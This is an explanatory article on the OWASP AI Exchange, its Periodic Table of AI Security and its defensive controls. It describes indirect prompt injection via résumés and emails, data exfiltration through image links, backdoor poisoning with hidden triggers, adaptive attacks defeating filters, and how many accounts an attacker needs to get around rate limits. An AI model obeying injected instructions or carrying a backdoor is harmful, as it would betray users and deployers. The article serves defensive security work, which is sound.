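# The OWASP AI Exchange: its security controls and the Periodic Table of AI Security

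## What the AI Exchange is and how its periodic table works

The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide to protecting AI systems from attack. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write guidance on software security. Programmers know it best for its Top 10 list of weaknesses in web applications. The Exchange covers all kinds of AI, including large language models, fraud classifiers, rule-based expert systems and even lookup tables built from statistics. It describes more than 50 countermeasures, and its Periodic Table of AI Security matches countermeasures to the attacks they work against.

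### History and standing

Rob van der Veer, chief AI officer at Software Improvement Group, began the project in October 2022 as the AI Security and Privacy Guide. A year later it became the AI Exchange, a name chosen to highlight global collaboration, according to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*. In March 2025 OWASP gave it flagship status, which the foundation reserves for its most important projects. The text carries a CC0 dedication, so anyone may copy or adapt it without permission or credit. It changes constantly, so any statement about its contents needs a date. OWASP put the length at over 200 pages in August 2025, and the home page of OWASP's *AI Exchange* gave 383 in November 2026.

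The Exchange owes much of its standing to its work on formal standards. Its contributors have an official liaison with the committees that write them, and by OWASP's count they have contributed 70 pages each to the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the European prEN 18282. ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats specific to AI systems, on 14 October 2026. The European text, which covers the cybersecurity of systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, is still a draft. National standards bodies had from 7 May to 6 July 2026 to comment on it, according to the Serbian catalogue entry, ISS's *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026). The entry for CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) marks the draft as not harmonised, so a company following it does not yet gain a legal presumption of complying with the act.

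The committee may well have condensed the pages it received, though. IsecT, a firm that tracks the ISO security standards, describes the published text in *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026) as offering about a page of advice on each of a dozen or more threats.

OWASP also claims that the Exchange "represents the consensus on AI security and privacy". The author group is large (over 170 people in October 2026), but OWASP selects its members. The project's 2026 roadmap still includes "solving gaps" between the Exchange and the frameworks of other bodies, such as the US standards agency NIST, which suggests that the field does not fully agree.

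### Assets, threats and impacts

An asset is something worth protecting. AI-specific assets include the training data, the model, its input and output, and its intended behaviour. They also include augmentation data, which is whatever the system automatically adds to the model's input, such as retrieved documents, stored memory, or a system prompt (standing instructions to the model). A threat is a kind of attack that could harm an asset, and it becomes a risk when it can exploit a weakness in a particular system. A control is a measure that makes an attack less likely or less harmful. OWASP writes control names in capitals, for example LEAST MODEL PRIVILEGE.

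The attack surface is where and when an attacker can act. The August 2026 edition of OWASP's *AI Security Overview* lists three kinds. An attacker can act during development, when engineers gather data and train or obtain the model. Once the system is running, an attacker can attack through the model's input, simply by using the system, or by other means, such as breaking in to steal what users have typed.

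In this scheme, attackers aim to disclose secrets, deceive by manipulating the model's behaviour, or cause disruption. OWASP divides these three goals into six impacts, and the first column of the periodic table matches them almost one for one.

| Attacker's goal | Impact | Rows in the periodic table |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Training or test data leak | 3 |
| Disclose | The model leaks: its parameters, or the process and data behind them | 3 |
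| Disclose | Input or augmentation data leak | 1 |
| Deceive | The model behaves in a way its owner does not want | 7 |
| Disrupt | The model stops working, or misbehaves enough to disturb operations | 1 |
| Disrupt or disclose | Assets that are not specific to AI suffer harm | 3 (under "any asset") |

The AI Exchange covers manipulation by attackers. It excludes failures that no attacker caused, however harmful, such as a chatbot inventing a court ruling or a hiring model picking up a bias from its training data. It also leaves threats to ordinary assets, such as a database of user accounts, to existing security guidance. OWASP presents the Exchange as an extension of an organisation's existing security programme.

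Neither boundary is strict, because OVERSIGHT and several other controls also catch mistakes that no attacker caused, and the last two rows of the periodic table only refer to conventional security. ISO/IEC 27090 has a similar focus on deliberate attacks, and IsecT criticises it for largely disregarding accidents such as design flaws and bugs.

### Reading a row

OWASP's *AI Exchange* (2026), a snapshot of the whole guide from 21 April 2026, contains the full table, which has 18 rows and four columns. The first column gives the asset and the impact on it, using the classic security terms confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with the asset) and availability (the asset works when needed). The second column gives the attack surface, the third the threat, and the fourth the controls.

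Asset and attack surface need separate columns because the same loss can happen in different ways. Training data can leak when someone hacks the database during development. Even if the database is secure, the data can leak through membership inference, in which an attacker feeds a person's data to the finished model and works out from details of the output whether that person's data was in the training set.

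Take the row for indirect prompt injection. Here an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, say a résumé that a recruiting system inserts into its prompt. The asset is the model's behaviour, the impact is a loss of integrity, and the attack surface is the use of the model at runtime. The controls column has three entries:

- "Limit unwanted behavior", which stands for a whole group of controls, most of which reduce the damage if the manipulation works. OVERSIGHT and LEAST MODEL PRIVILEGE belong to it.
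- PROMPT INJECTION I/O HANDLING, which filters or flags suspicious input and output.
- INPUT SEGREGATION, which keeps untrusted data apart from the instructions the model should follow.

The row for data poisoning is longer and shows how OWASP builds the table. The asset and impact are again the integrity of the model's behaviour, but the attack surface is the engineering environment, where an attacker tampers with training or fine-tuning data. The controls are listed in layers joined by the word "plus". The first layer limits unwanted behaviour. The second covers development in general: a secure development environment, data segregation, federated learning (training on data that stays in separate places) and supply chain management. The third is MODEL ENSEMBLE, the use of several models together, which OWASP lists against every kind of model poisoning during development. The last contains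 the five controls aimed at poisoned data: MORE TRAIN DATA, DATA QUALITY CONTROL, TRAIN DATA DISTORTION, POISON ROBUST MODEL and TRAIN ADVERSARIAL. The layers match the nesting of the guide's chapters, from development threats to model poisoning to data poisoning, so the "plus" signs mark how specific a control is, not how well it works.

In model exfiltration, an attacker queries a model many times and uses the inputs and outputs to train an imitation. The asset is now the model, the impact is a loss of confidentiality, and the attack surface is ordinary use of the model. Four controls apply: MONITOR USE, RATE LIMIT, MODEL ACCESS CONTROL and UNWANTED INPUT SERIES HANDLING, which looks for suspicious patterns across many queries. The row rightly omits limiting unwanted behaviour, because the model is working as its owner intended and the problem is who queries it and how often.

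### What the rows share

The 18 rows reuse a fairly small set of control groups. All seven rows on the integrity of model behaviour begin with limiting unwanted behaviour. MONITOR USE, RATE LIMIT and MODEL ACCESS CONTROL appear together in six rows: direct prompt injection, evasion (misleading a model with crafted data), the two leaks of training data through use, model exfiltration, and resource exhaustion. Setting up good monitoring once therefore helps address a third of the rows. The controls for a secure development environment appear in five rows.

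Six governance controls appear in no row because, according to a note above the table, they apply to all threats. They are AI PROGRAM, SEC PROGRAM, DEV PROGRAM, SEC DEV PROGRAM, CHECK COMPLIANCE and SEC EDUCATE, and they deal with inventories, responsibilities, policies and training. They are needed everywhere because, as OWASP explains, an organisation's security programme assesses AI systems provided that someone has entered them in its records. If the security team doesn't know that a department runs a chatbot, it won't look up the chatbot's threats in the table.

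### Changes since August 2025

The April 2026 table has 18 rows, as the August 2025 table did, but OWASP has rewritten many of them. These are the main differences.

| Threat in August 2025 | Name in April 2026 | Change in the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Unchanged | Gains monitoring, rate limits, access control and MODEL ALIGNMENT; PROMPT INJECTION I/O HANDLING replaces input validation |
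| Indirect prompt injection | Unchanged | PROMPT INJECTION I/O HANDLING replaces input validation |
| Evasion | Unchanged | Gains UNWANTED INPUT SERIES HANDLING; two detection controls have new names |
| Model inversion and membership inference | Unchanged | Gains UNWANTED INPUT SERIES HANDLING |
| Model theft through use | Model exfiltration | Gains UNWANTED INPUT SERIES HANDLING |
| Denial of model service | AI resource exhaustion | None |

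The row for direct prompt injection changed most. In August 2025 it had two entries that a deployer could use, limiting unwanted behaviour and validating input, followed by a vague reference to "further controls implemented in the model itself". The newer row names that missing control MODEL ALIGNMENT, which means training and instructions that steer the model towards intended behaviour. It also adds measures that the deployer can take because the attacker is a user of the system, such as identifying users, monitoring them and slowing them down.

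OWASP did not add those measures to the row for indirect prompt injection. Leaving out access control and rate limits makes some sense, because the attacker may never use the system directly. The omission of monitoring is harder to defend, because OWASP's chapter on input threats presents MONITOR USE as a control for input threats in general. In August 2026, OWASP also recommended it for agents, which are AI systems whose output can trigger actions without a person approving each one.

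The renaming also creates a small practical problem, because a company policy from 2025 that requires DETECT ODD INPUT uses the old name for a control now called ANOMALOUS INPUT HANDLING. The December 2025 edition of OWASP's *AI Security Overview* still used the old threat names, so those names changed in the first months of 2026.

### Other lists

Several resources are easy to mistake for the periodic table. The closest is the Exchange's AI security matrix, which has the same rows but no controls column. It helps readers see which threats exist before they consider controls. In October 2026 OWASP also had a seven-row table of general risk areas, such as "sensitive data exposure" or "data and model supply chain", which listed the groups of controls to review for each. A manager can start with a general concern in that table and move to the periodic table after identifying a specific threat.

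OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications comes from a sister project on generative AI. The list is meant to raise awareness and covers only the most severe risks of large language models, and OWASP warns that it is deliberately incomplete. The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is a structured checklist of requirements, with three levels of verification, for people who have to check a system. The periodic table contains no requirements, so an auditor could fail a system against AISVS but not against the table.

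MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Defenders use it to describe what an intruder did or might do next. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes both ATLAS and the LLM Top 10 as limited in their coverage of the AI lifecycle, agents and harmful content. Cisco was presenting its own framework and had a reason to criticise its rivals, but the same criticisms are a fair test of the periodic table. The table handles the lifecycle well because its attack surface column separates development from use. It covers little harmful content beyond the rows on manipulated behaviour, and it has a specific gap in its treatment of agents.

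### Limits and missing rows

OWASP does not rank the controls in a row or give a figure for how much any of them reduces a risk. The evasion row, for example, has seven specific controls in addition to the shared groups, and the table gives no basis for choosing two of them on a limited budget. A longer row does not mean that a threat is better defended against. In the text around the table, OWASP cautions that many controls are expensive and that those that alter the training process or the data can have unintended side effects on the model, so implementing every control in a row could make the model worse.

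Real attacks also span multiple rows. OWASP gives the example of an adversary who breaks into a development environment, steals the model, experiments on the copy to find a manipulated input that works, and then uses that input on the deployed system. The theft and the manipulated input are in different rows, and the table does not connect them, even though the theft makes the later attack easier and lets the attacker prepare it unseen.

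The matrix has at least one clear error. Its last row covers generic threats to the development environment and the supply chain, but the attack surface is labeled "Runtime - All IT". This label was there in August 2025 and was still there in October 2026.

The missing rows matter more. The April 2026 snapshot has separate chapters on three threats that the table leaves out:

- leaks of source code or configuration
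- direct leaks of augmentation data
- augmentation data manipulation, in which an attacker alters what the system feeds to the model, for instance by forging the date or source of a stored document

By August 2026 there was a fourth, agent message structure manipulation, which OWASP's *Input threats* defines as forging or altering the structured messages that agents exchange. None of the four had a row in the October 2026 matrix. OWASP bases the matrix on the periodic table, so the table very probably lacked them too. By then OWASP had changed its description of the matrix from "all threats and risks" to "the key threats and risks", which is more accurate.

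The gap is inconsistent with OWASP's advice on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common design in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. In October 2026 OWASP reviewed the threats to such systems, including manipulation and direct leaks of augmentation data, and said the periodic table already lists the controls for each. Going by the matrix, it does not. The controls do exist. AUGMENTATION DATA INTEGRITY protects the added data from tampering, and AUGMENTATION DATA CONFIDENTIALITY keeps it secret, but the table of general risk areas includes only the confidentiality control.

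A team that builds a RAG system and works only from the April table would find two closely related rows, indirect prompt injection and data poisoning. Neither contains AUGMENTATION DATA INTEGRITY, the control OWASP wrote for this threat. The team would have to read the chapter on runtime threats to find it.

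## Controls that prevent or detect attacks

OWASP lists controls by threat and also groups them by the kind of work they involve. In August 2026 the overview page of the OWASP AI Exchange had four categories. "Manage" covers governance, suppliers and conventional security (measures that any IT system may need, such as encryption). "Have resilient models" covers changes to the training data or training process that make a model harder to mislead. "Watch" covers filters and monitoring on the running system. "Limit" covers reducing the sensitive data a system holds and restricting what its model can do, so it matters most once an attack has succeeded. AUGMENTATION DATA INTEGRITY, the control missing from the periodic table, is listed under "Manage".

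The four categories split into eight subcategories. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, uses the same eight in its *Critical AI Security Guidelines*. This match is weak evidence that the scheme is right, because SANS aligned its guidelines with the Exchange and lists Rob van der Veer as a contributor.

### Manage: governance

AI PROGRAM is the first of the six governance controls because the others depend on the inventory it produces. The organisation surveys its departments for current and planned uses of AI, assesses the impact of each (including whether it is legal and whether the task needs AI at all), and assigns someone responsibility for it. Under SEC PROGRAM, the security team adds AI assets to its existing risk analysis, so that model parameters get the same attention as a customer database. DEV PROGRAM extends ordinary software practices, such as version control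 and automated tests, to data scientists. SEC DEV PROGRAM adds security work, including code review and penetration testing, in which testers attack the system with its owner's permission. SEC EDUCATE trains engineers and security staff in the threats to their own systems, and CHECK COMPLIANCE adds AI laws to the organisation's existing compliance work.

The OWASP AI Exchange's *1. General controls* argues throughout for extending existing processes to cover AI instead of building separate ones. Most organisations already have policies, risk analyses and lists of the services they use. Most of the controls are also familiar security measures, unless the organisation trains its own model. A separate process for AI would duplicate much of this work.

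Data scientists concentrate on getting a model to work and often neglect automated tests, because they take the model's good performance as proof that the code is correct. OWASP cites a 2023 benchmark from Software Improvement Group, van der Veer's employer, in which the industry average for automated testing was 43% of code, compared with an often-cited recommendation of 80%. OWASP recommends mixing data scientists and software engineers in the same teams to address this.

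The argument is sound up to a point, but existing processes rest on assumptions that don't hold for AI. In ordinary software development, engineers usually test with fake data and keep real data in the live system. AI engineers need real data to train a model, so the development environment may hold the most sensitive copy. ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, doesn't explicitly cover the security of that environment. A company that only declared its AI systems "in scope" of an existing programme could easily leave the training data unprotected.

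### From the AI Act to controls

CHECK COMPLIANCE includes a table that connects legal duties, mostly from the EU's AI Act, to controls in the Exchange. These were the main connections in August 2026.

| Article of the AI Act | Subject | Linked control |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | Prohibited uses and the classification of systems | Impact analysis within AI PROGRAM |
| 10 | Data quality | DATA QUALITY CONTROL |
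| 12 | Logging | MONITOR USE |
| 13 and 50 | Transparency | AI TRANSPARENCY, OVERSIGHT |
| 14 | Human oversight | OVERSIGHT |
| 25 | Taking on a provider's duties, for instance by substantially modifying a system | None |
| 73 | Reporting serious incidents | SEC PROGRAM, MONITOR USE |

A linked control rarely covers the whole legal duty. For example, Article 10 also requires developers to examine training data for bias, whereas DATA QUALITY CONTROL is mainly for detecting tampering. OWASP leaves the legal analysis to the organisation's compliance staff and warns against using the law as a complete list of risks. The act protects individuals and society, so a company that fully complied with it could still lose its trade secrets.

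The table also has no row for Article 15, the act's main provision on cybersecurity for high-risk systems. This is surprising because the article names data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples, which are the Exchange's core subjects. OWASP may regard the draft standard prEN 18282 as the place for that detail, but a compliance officer working from the table would miss the article that matters most here. The list of national laws beside the table dates from the end of 2023 and includes a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025.

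### Manage: the supply chain

Software companies already check the code they get from others. The SUPPLY CHAIN MANAGE control extends those checks to data, models, model hosting, and the outside tools and services that an agent uses while it runs, which OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats* calls "abilities". The supplier may be another department of the same company.

The supply chain can be long. In OWASP's example, a company fine-tunes a base model from vendor A with data from source X. Vendor A says it trained the model on data from sources Y and Z, and vendor B labelled the data from Z. If the finished model misbehaves, the company needs to know which part of this chain to suspect, so it records each model and dataset's origin, version, responsible party and hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash, so engineers can recompute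 it before use and compare it with the recorded one.

Hashes are especially important for datasets that consist of links. LAION-400M, a large image dataset for training, stores web addresses instead of the images themselves. Whoever controls one of those addresses can replace the image after the dataset's makers have checked it. A hash of each original image makes it possible to detect the replacement.

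Models need their own inspection because files in some formats can run code when loaded. For models from less trusted sources, OWASP recommends scanning the file before opening it, then running the model in an isolated environment and watching for unexpected network traffic or system commands.

A matching hash or a valid signature proves that the file is the one the supplier released. It doesn't show that the supplier was honest or careful, and the checks will pass even if someone poisoned the model before its release. OWASP accepts that trust in suppliers "often remain[s] probabilistic".

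The argument for extending existing processes is also hardest to make for supply chains. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls for specialised approaches across data, infrastructure, models and applications. OWASP partly agrees, conceding that classic supply chain management may not fully cover AI development, particularly work in notebooks (interactive documents in which data scientists write and run code). Both want new checks, but OWASP wants the existing supply chain team to run them.

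### Manage: conventional security for AI assets

DEV SECURITY protects the environment where engineers build the model. It extends ordinary security measures, such as encryption, access control, staff screening and virus scanning, to cover training data, test data, model parameters and technical documentation. Engineers also check hashes of these assets when they build and deploy the system, and monitor for suspicious changes, such as edits to the training data outside office hours. The control protects against intruders who could steal the data or poison it.

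RUNTIME MODEL CONFIDENTIALITY deals with theft of the model from the live system. OWASP AI Exchange's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* recommends protecting the stored parameters with access control and encryption, and using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read. An attacker may also learn about a model indirectly, from its response times or the power it draws. Random delays and physical shielding make those signals less useful. Even a company that doesn't mind losing its intellectual property needs this control, because a stolen copy helps attackers prepare other attacks.

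The ENCODE MODEL OUTPUT control guards against code in a model's output. Suppose an attacker manipulates a chatbot into including JavaScript in its answer. If the website inserts that answer directly into the page, the user's browser may run the script. Output encoding converts the characters that a browser would treat as code into harmless equivalents, so the script appears as text. Web developers have done this with user comments for decades, and the main change is to treat output from the company's own model as untrusted too.

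OWASP includes a related attack under the same threat, in which the model's answer contains an image link with private data in the address. The browser sends the data to the attacker when it fetches the image. Encoding helps less if the application is designed to display images from model output. The developer would also have to restrict which sites the application can load images from.

### Resilient models: adversarial training

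OWASP warns that controls can be expensive and harm normal performance. This applies most strongly to this second category, and TRAIN ADVERSARIAL is the clearest example. It defends mainly against evasion, especially by small changes to an input such as an image.

The developer first attacks the model in the same way. A simple method, which OWASP describes in its chapter on input threats, computes the change $p$ to an image $x$ as

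$$p = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, l))$$

Here $J$ is the model's error, $\theta$ its parameters and $l$ the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the error. The method changes each pixel's brightness by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Stronger versions take several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

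The developer then adds the altered image to the training data with its *correct* label and trains the model on it. Repeating this throughout training amounts to solving

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, l)\Big]$$

The developer looks for parameters that keep the average error low even when an attacker picks the worst permitted change $\delta$ for each image. Training must search for that change, and a ten-step search adds ten gradient calculations for every one that ordinary training needs.

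Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much protection this gives. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Their best model classified 74% of the attacked images correctly, while an ordinary model gets almost none right. On normal images, their model scored about 94%, making several times as many mistakes as the best ordinary classifiers, which come close to 100%.

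The value of adversarial training depends on how often attacks happen. With these figures, it raises accuracy by about 74 percentage points on attacked images and lowers it by about 6 on normal ones. If all mistakes are equally harmful, it reduces total harm only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. Few systems face a rate near that, so the control makes most sense where a successful attack does far more damage than an ordinary mistake.

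The result also covers only attacks that make tiny changes across the whole image, not attacks such as putting a visible sticker on a road sign. OWASP warns that adversarial training may not generalise to new attack methods.

### Resilient models: poisoned data

OWASP divides data poisoning into sabotage, which makes the model perform badly on regular inputs, and backdoor attacks, in which the model behaves normally until it receives a specific trigger. For example, a fraud detector with a backdoor might approve any payment of one particular amount.

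DATA QUALITY CONTROL aims to find poisoned examples before training. Engineers check formats and permitted values, compare hashes, and look for examples that differ statistically from the rest. They can also check which neurons the examples activate in a model trained on the data, since examples with a trigger may activate a distinct group. Another test, Reject on Negative Impact, measures how each example affects the model's performance and discards those that worsen it.

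OWASP suggests two thresholds, one for removing examples that deviate strongly and a lower one for investigating those that deviate moderately. But rare examples may be valid, and removing them makes the model worse at unusual cases. A careful attacker also makes poisoned examples look ordinary.

If poisoned data gets past other controls, or if the model came from a supplier, POISON ROBUST MODEL offers ways to reduce the effects of poisoning after training. Engineers can prune the model by removing neurons it doesn't need for its normal task, in the hope that any backdoor depends on them. They can also retrain the model on clean data to overwrite what it learned from the poisoned data.

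A more drastic form of retraining, selective amnesia, has two steps. Engineers first retrain the model on clean data with *random* labels, which erases both its proper task and the backdoor. They then retrain it on a small set of correctly labelled examples, which restores only the proper task. They don't need to know what the trigger is. According to OWASP, the method needs clean data equal to only about 0.1% of the original training set, and it ran about 30 times faster than training from scratch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. MNIST is one of the easiest problems in machine learning, so we can infer little from the speed figure about large language models.

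In CONTINUOUS VALIDATION, engineers regularly run the finished model on a fixed set of test cases and investigate if its score drops. This works well against sabotage, which affects how the model handles regular inputs and so lowers the score. If they test before deployment, they may catch the problem before it reaches users.

Testing usually misses a backdoor because the test set doesn't contain the trigger. If the fraud detector's trigger amount occurs in one payment in a million, a test set of 10,000 payments has about a 1% chance of including it. Even if it did, one wrong answer in 10,000 would barely change the score. Repeating the same test doesn't help, and a random sample would have to be much larger to help much. OWASP therefore describes the control as typically unsuitable for detecting backdoors. It also advises storing the test data separately from the model and the training data,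 since an attacker who can change all of them can make a corrupted model appear healthy.

### Watch: monitoring and rate limits

MONITOR USE means recording how people and other systems use a model, looking for signs of attack and responding to them. The same input can produce different outputs, so to work out what happened, investigators need the input, output, model version and settings as well as the ordinary log of system events. For agents, OWASP also recommends recording every use of a tool and every change to stored memory. Reviewers can then compare an agent's stated plan with its actions, although OWASP cautions that stated reasoning is model output and may not match the computation behind it.

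Monitoring reduces harm only if it leads to a response. OWASP advises teams to decide in advance which signs of an attack should trigger an automatic block and which a person should review. Blocking too readily disrupts legitimate users, but waiting for a person may take too long when an agent is already acting on an attacker's instructions.

RATE LIMIT restricts how often each user can query the model. Many attacks need thousands of attempts, so slowing them down gives the monitoring team time to notice. If an attack needs $N$ queries and the attacker has $k$ accounts, each allowed $r$ queries a minute, it takes

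$$T = \frac{N}{k\,r} \text{ minutes}$$

In OWASP's example, an attacker who sends one query a minute from a single account needs about 167 hours, or roughly a week, to send 10,000 queries. With ten accounts, the attack takes about 17 hours and could finish before anyone checks the logs.

For this reason OWASP also advises a cap on total use across all accounts. This works well on a quiet internal system, where the cap can be low, but is much less effective on a busy public service. If legitimate users send 500 queries a minute and the cap is 600, an attacker with enough accounts can use the remaining 100 and finish in 100 minutes. An attacker who fills the cap also locks out everyone else. OWASP also advises making new accounts harder to create, for instance through identity checks, which is probably more useful for a public service.

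The number of queries also varies greatly between attacks. OWASP estimates that evasion takes thousands of queries when the attacker knows nothing about the model, and about a tenth as many when the attacker knows it fully. An attacker who prepares the input on a similar model needs no test queries on the target. Prompt injection may take dozens to hundreds of attempts, and 100 attempts take less than two hours at one a minute. Rate limits therefore work well against slow, systematic probing but poorly against prompt injection.

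### Watch: filtering prompt injection

PROMPT INJECTION I/O HANDLING combines several filters. The system first converts text to a standard form and removes invisible characters, so that later checks run on the same words the model will receive. It then searches for phrases that look like attempts to give the model new instructions. Because people can phrase an instruction in many ways, OWASP recommends using a second language model as a judge in high-risk situations. The system also checks the main model's output for leaked secrets or unexpected actions.

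The judge adds delay and cost, and if an outside company runs it, users' prompts go to that company. The judge is also a language model, so an attacker may be able to manipulate it too. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages would raise 1,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives 100,000 such messages daily. Filters' accuracy also varies by language, and OWASP advises measuring how many attacks each filter misses in every language the system supports.

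In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, including filters. Attackers who adapted to the defence defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of many of these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates because they had tested them on a fixed set of known attacks.

OWASP takes the same view of fixed tests in its August 2026 text and says that prompt injection "is not solvable at the model layer alone". It still recommends filters because they stop cruder attempts and make the other controls more effective, but it advises teams to assume that some injections will succeed and to design the rest of the system to minimize the harm.

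## Controls that limit the damage of a successful attack

OWASP's case for planning around a successful attack is an argument in three steps:

1. A model can always be wrong, and attackers can always find some way to manipulate it.
2. No filter or training method removes that possibility.
3. So the system around the model must limit what a manipulated model can reveal or do.

The November 2026 edition of the OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* uses the term "blast radius control" for this.

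A machine-learning model generalises from examples, so it will get some cases wrong even when nobody interferes. Tests can't rule out these errors because they cover only the inputs and settings that the testers chose. Language models have a further weakness, which is that they receive instructions and data in the same prompt. Parameterised queries solved a similar problem in databases by keeping commands separate from user input, but OWASP points out that prompts have no equivalent.

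The claim about filters and training rests on experience rather than proof. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences for agents on five models, using attacks that adapted to each defence. One filter stopped every attack in the standard fixed set, but adaptive attacks got past it 28% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, and under 5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Future models may be much more resistant, but the argument still holds because a team that sees no successful attacks in its tests can't conclude that none exist.

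The conclusion also depends on a premise that OWASP leaves mostly unstated, that controls outside the model are more reliable than the model. There is good reason to think so, because a permission check is ordinary code and gives the same result however persuasive the prompt is, although people can still misconfigure it.

### Holding less data

An attacker can't steal data that the system doesn't hold. Under DATA MINIMIZE, engineers remove fields and records that the system doesn't need. They can test whether a field is needed by training the model without it and checking whether performance drops. Models often cope with missing fields better than conventional software does, so engineers may be able to remove more than they expect. ALLOWED DATA means removing data that the organisation isn't permitted to use for this purpose, such as personal data that customers supplied for something else.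 SHORT RETAIN means deleting or anonymising data once nobody needs it.

SHORT RETAIN conflicts with MONITOR USE, because investigators want detailed logs and, according to OWASP, some regulations call for organisations to keep records for years. For systems that look up documents, OWASP suggests logging each passage's identifier and hash instead of its text. Someone who steals the log then learns little, but investigators can still trace a bad answer to its source if the organisation has kept the document.

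OBFUSCATE TRAINING DATA is for sensitive data that engineers can't remove because the model has to learn from it. They can replace names with codes (tokenisation), group exact values into broad categories, or add random noise to numbers. A more elaborate method, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, splits the data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on the answers to new examples, and the engineers add noise to the votes. A "student" model then learns only from the noisy results. With 100 teachers, a patient's record that is in only one part can change at most one of the 100 votes on an example, and the noise can hide that change.

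Tokenisation, which replaces names with codes, protects people less than it seems to. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that the remaining data, such as locations and times, may still identify someone, and that a thief who gets the table linking codes to names can reverse the process. It also describes tokenisation as in line with the principles of differential privacy, which is misleading because tokenisation lacks the mathematical guarantee that defines differential privacy.

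### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the result of a computation. Take a randomised procedure $M$, such as a training method with added noise, and two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that are identical except for one person's data. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

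When $\varepsilon$ is small, every result is about equally likely with or without that person. An attacker attempting membership inference therefore learns little from the result about whether the person was in the data.

If the attacker starts out 50% sure, seeing the result can raise their confidence to at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, because it multiplies the odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

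| $\varepsilon$ | Largest change in the odds | Attacker's highest confidence | Average error in a published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 73.1% | 1 |

The last column is for the standard way to publish a count, such as the number of patients with a certain diagnosis. One person changes the count by at most 1, so random noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$ is enough to hide the change.

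With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the attacker can barely do better than a coin toss, but with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 the attacker could be right almost three times in four. Each further release weakens the guarantee because the $\varepsilon$ values add up, so ten releases at 0.1 give the same guarantee as one at 1. Training a neural network uses the data many times, so engineers often accept a larger $\varepsilon$ and a slightly weaker definition of differential privacy.

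OWASP recommends no value of $\varepsilon$. It tells teams to balance privacy against accuracy, which leaves them with the hardest decision.

### Informing users without helping attackers

DISCRETE means limiting the technical information revealed about the system. The team considers the risk before publishing an article about its model's design, and keeps technical details out of the model's output. AI TRANSPARENCY, by contrast, means telling users more. They should know roughly how the system works, what kind of data went into it, how accurate it is and which security risks remain, so that they can decide how much to rely on it.

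OWASP advises teams to be transparent while minimising information that helps attackers. This only restates the problem, but OWASP also gives a more useful example, in which someone choosing an agent learns that untrusted data could manipulate it, what the consequences could be, and that it should have as few permissions as possible. This tells attackers little, since any competent attacker already assumes that agents are open to prompt injection. Publishing a filter's exact rules would help attackers a lot, with almost no benefit to users.

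Secrecy helps more against evasion than against prompt injection. In evasion, OWASP explains, an attacker who knows the model's internals can calculate misleading inputs efficiently, while one who doesn't has to search for them by sending queries. For prompt injection, Ma and colleagues used a simulated attacker that knew neither the model's internals nor which defence was running, and saw only whether each attempt worked. OWASP also sees an advantage in technology that attackers don't know well, but this advice is doubtful because defenders will have tested that technology less too.

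### Limiting what the model can do

LEAST MODEL PRIVILEGE means giving a model access only to the data and actions it needs. The OWASP AI Exchange uses the example of an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. The assistant acts with that user's rights, so it can't open anyone else's mail. It only needs to read email, so engineers also make its access read-only. If an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the whole mailbox, the assistant can't carry them out because it has no permission to send anything.

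Read-only access can't prevent misinformation in the summaries, though OWASP also lists that among the harms it should prevent. A manipulated assistant could still report that the user's bank has a new phone number, and the user might call that number.

The restriction has to be enforced outside the model, because an injected instruction could override a system prompt that tells the assistant never to send email. OWASP recommends a separate policy engine that checks each action before it happens and either allows or refuses it. The engine refuses by default, so an agent can do only what a rule allows.

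An agent's permissions can also change as it works. It might receive access for a single task and lose it when the task ends. If the agent reads something from an untrusted source, the system can withdraw its permission to write or send. When an agent passes work to another agent, the second should never get more permissions than the first. The policy engine keeps a running total for the session, since an attacker could otherwise split a forbidden transfer into many small permitted ones.

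A single agent with every permission is convenient but dangerous. Using many agents with narrow permissions is safer but less flexible. It takes more work to set up, and some tasks will fail because an agent lacks a permission that nobody foresaw it would need. OWASP notes that, for these reasons, users generally have an incentive not to restrict their agents. At a minimum, it recommends separate agents for permissions with severe effects, such as running commands.

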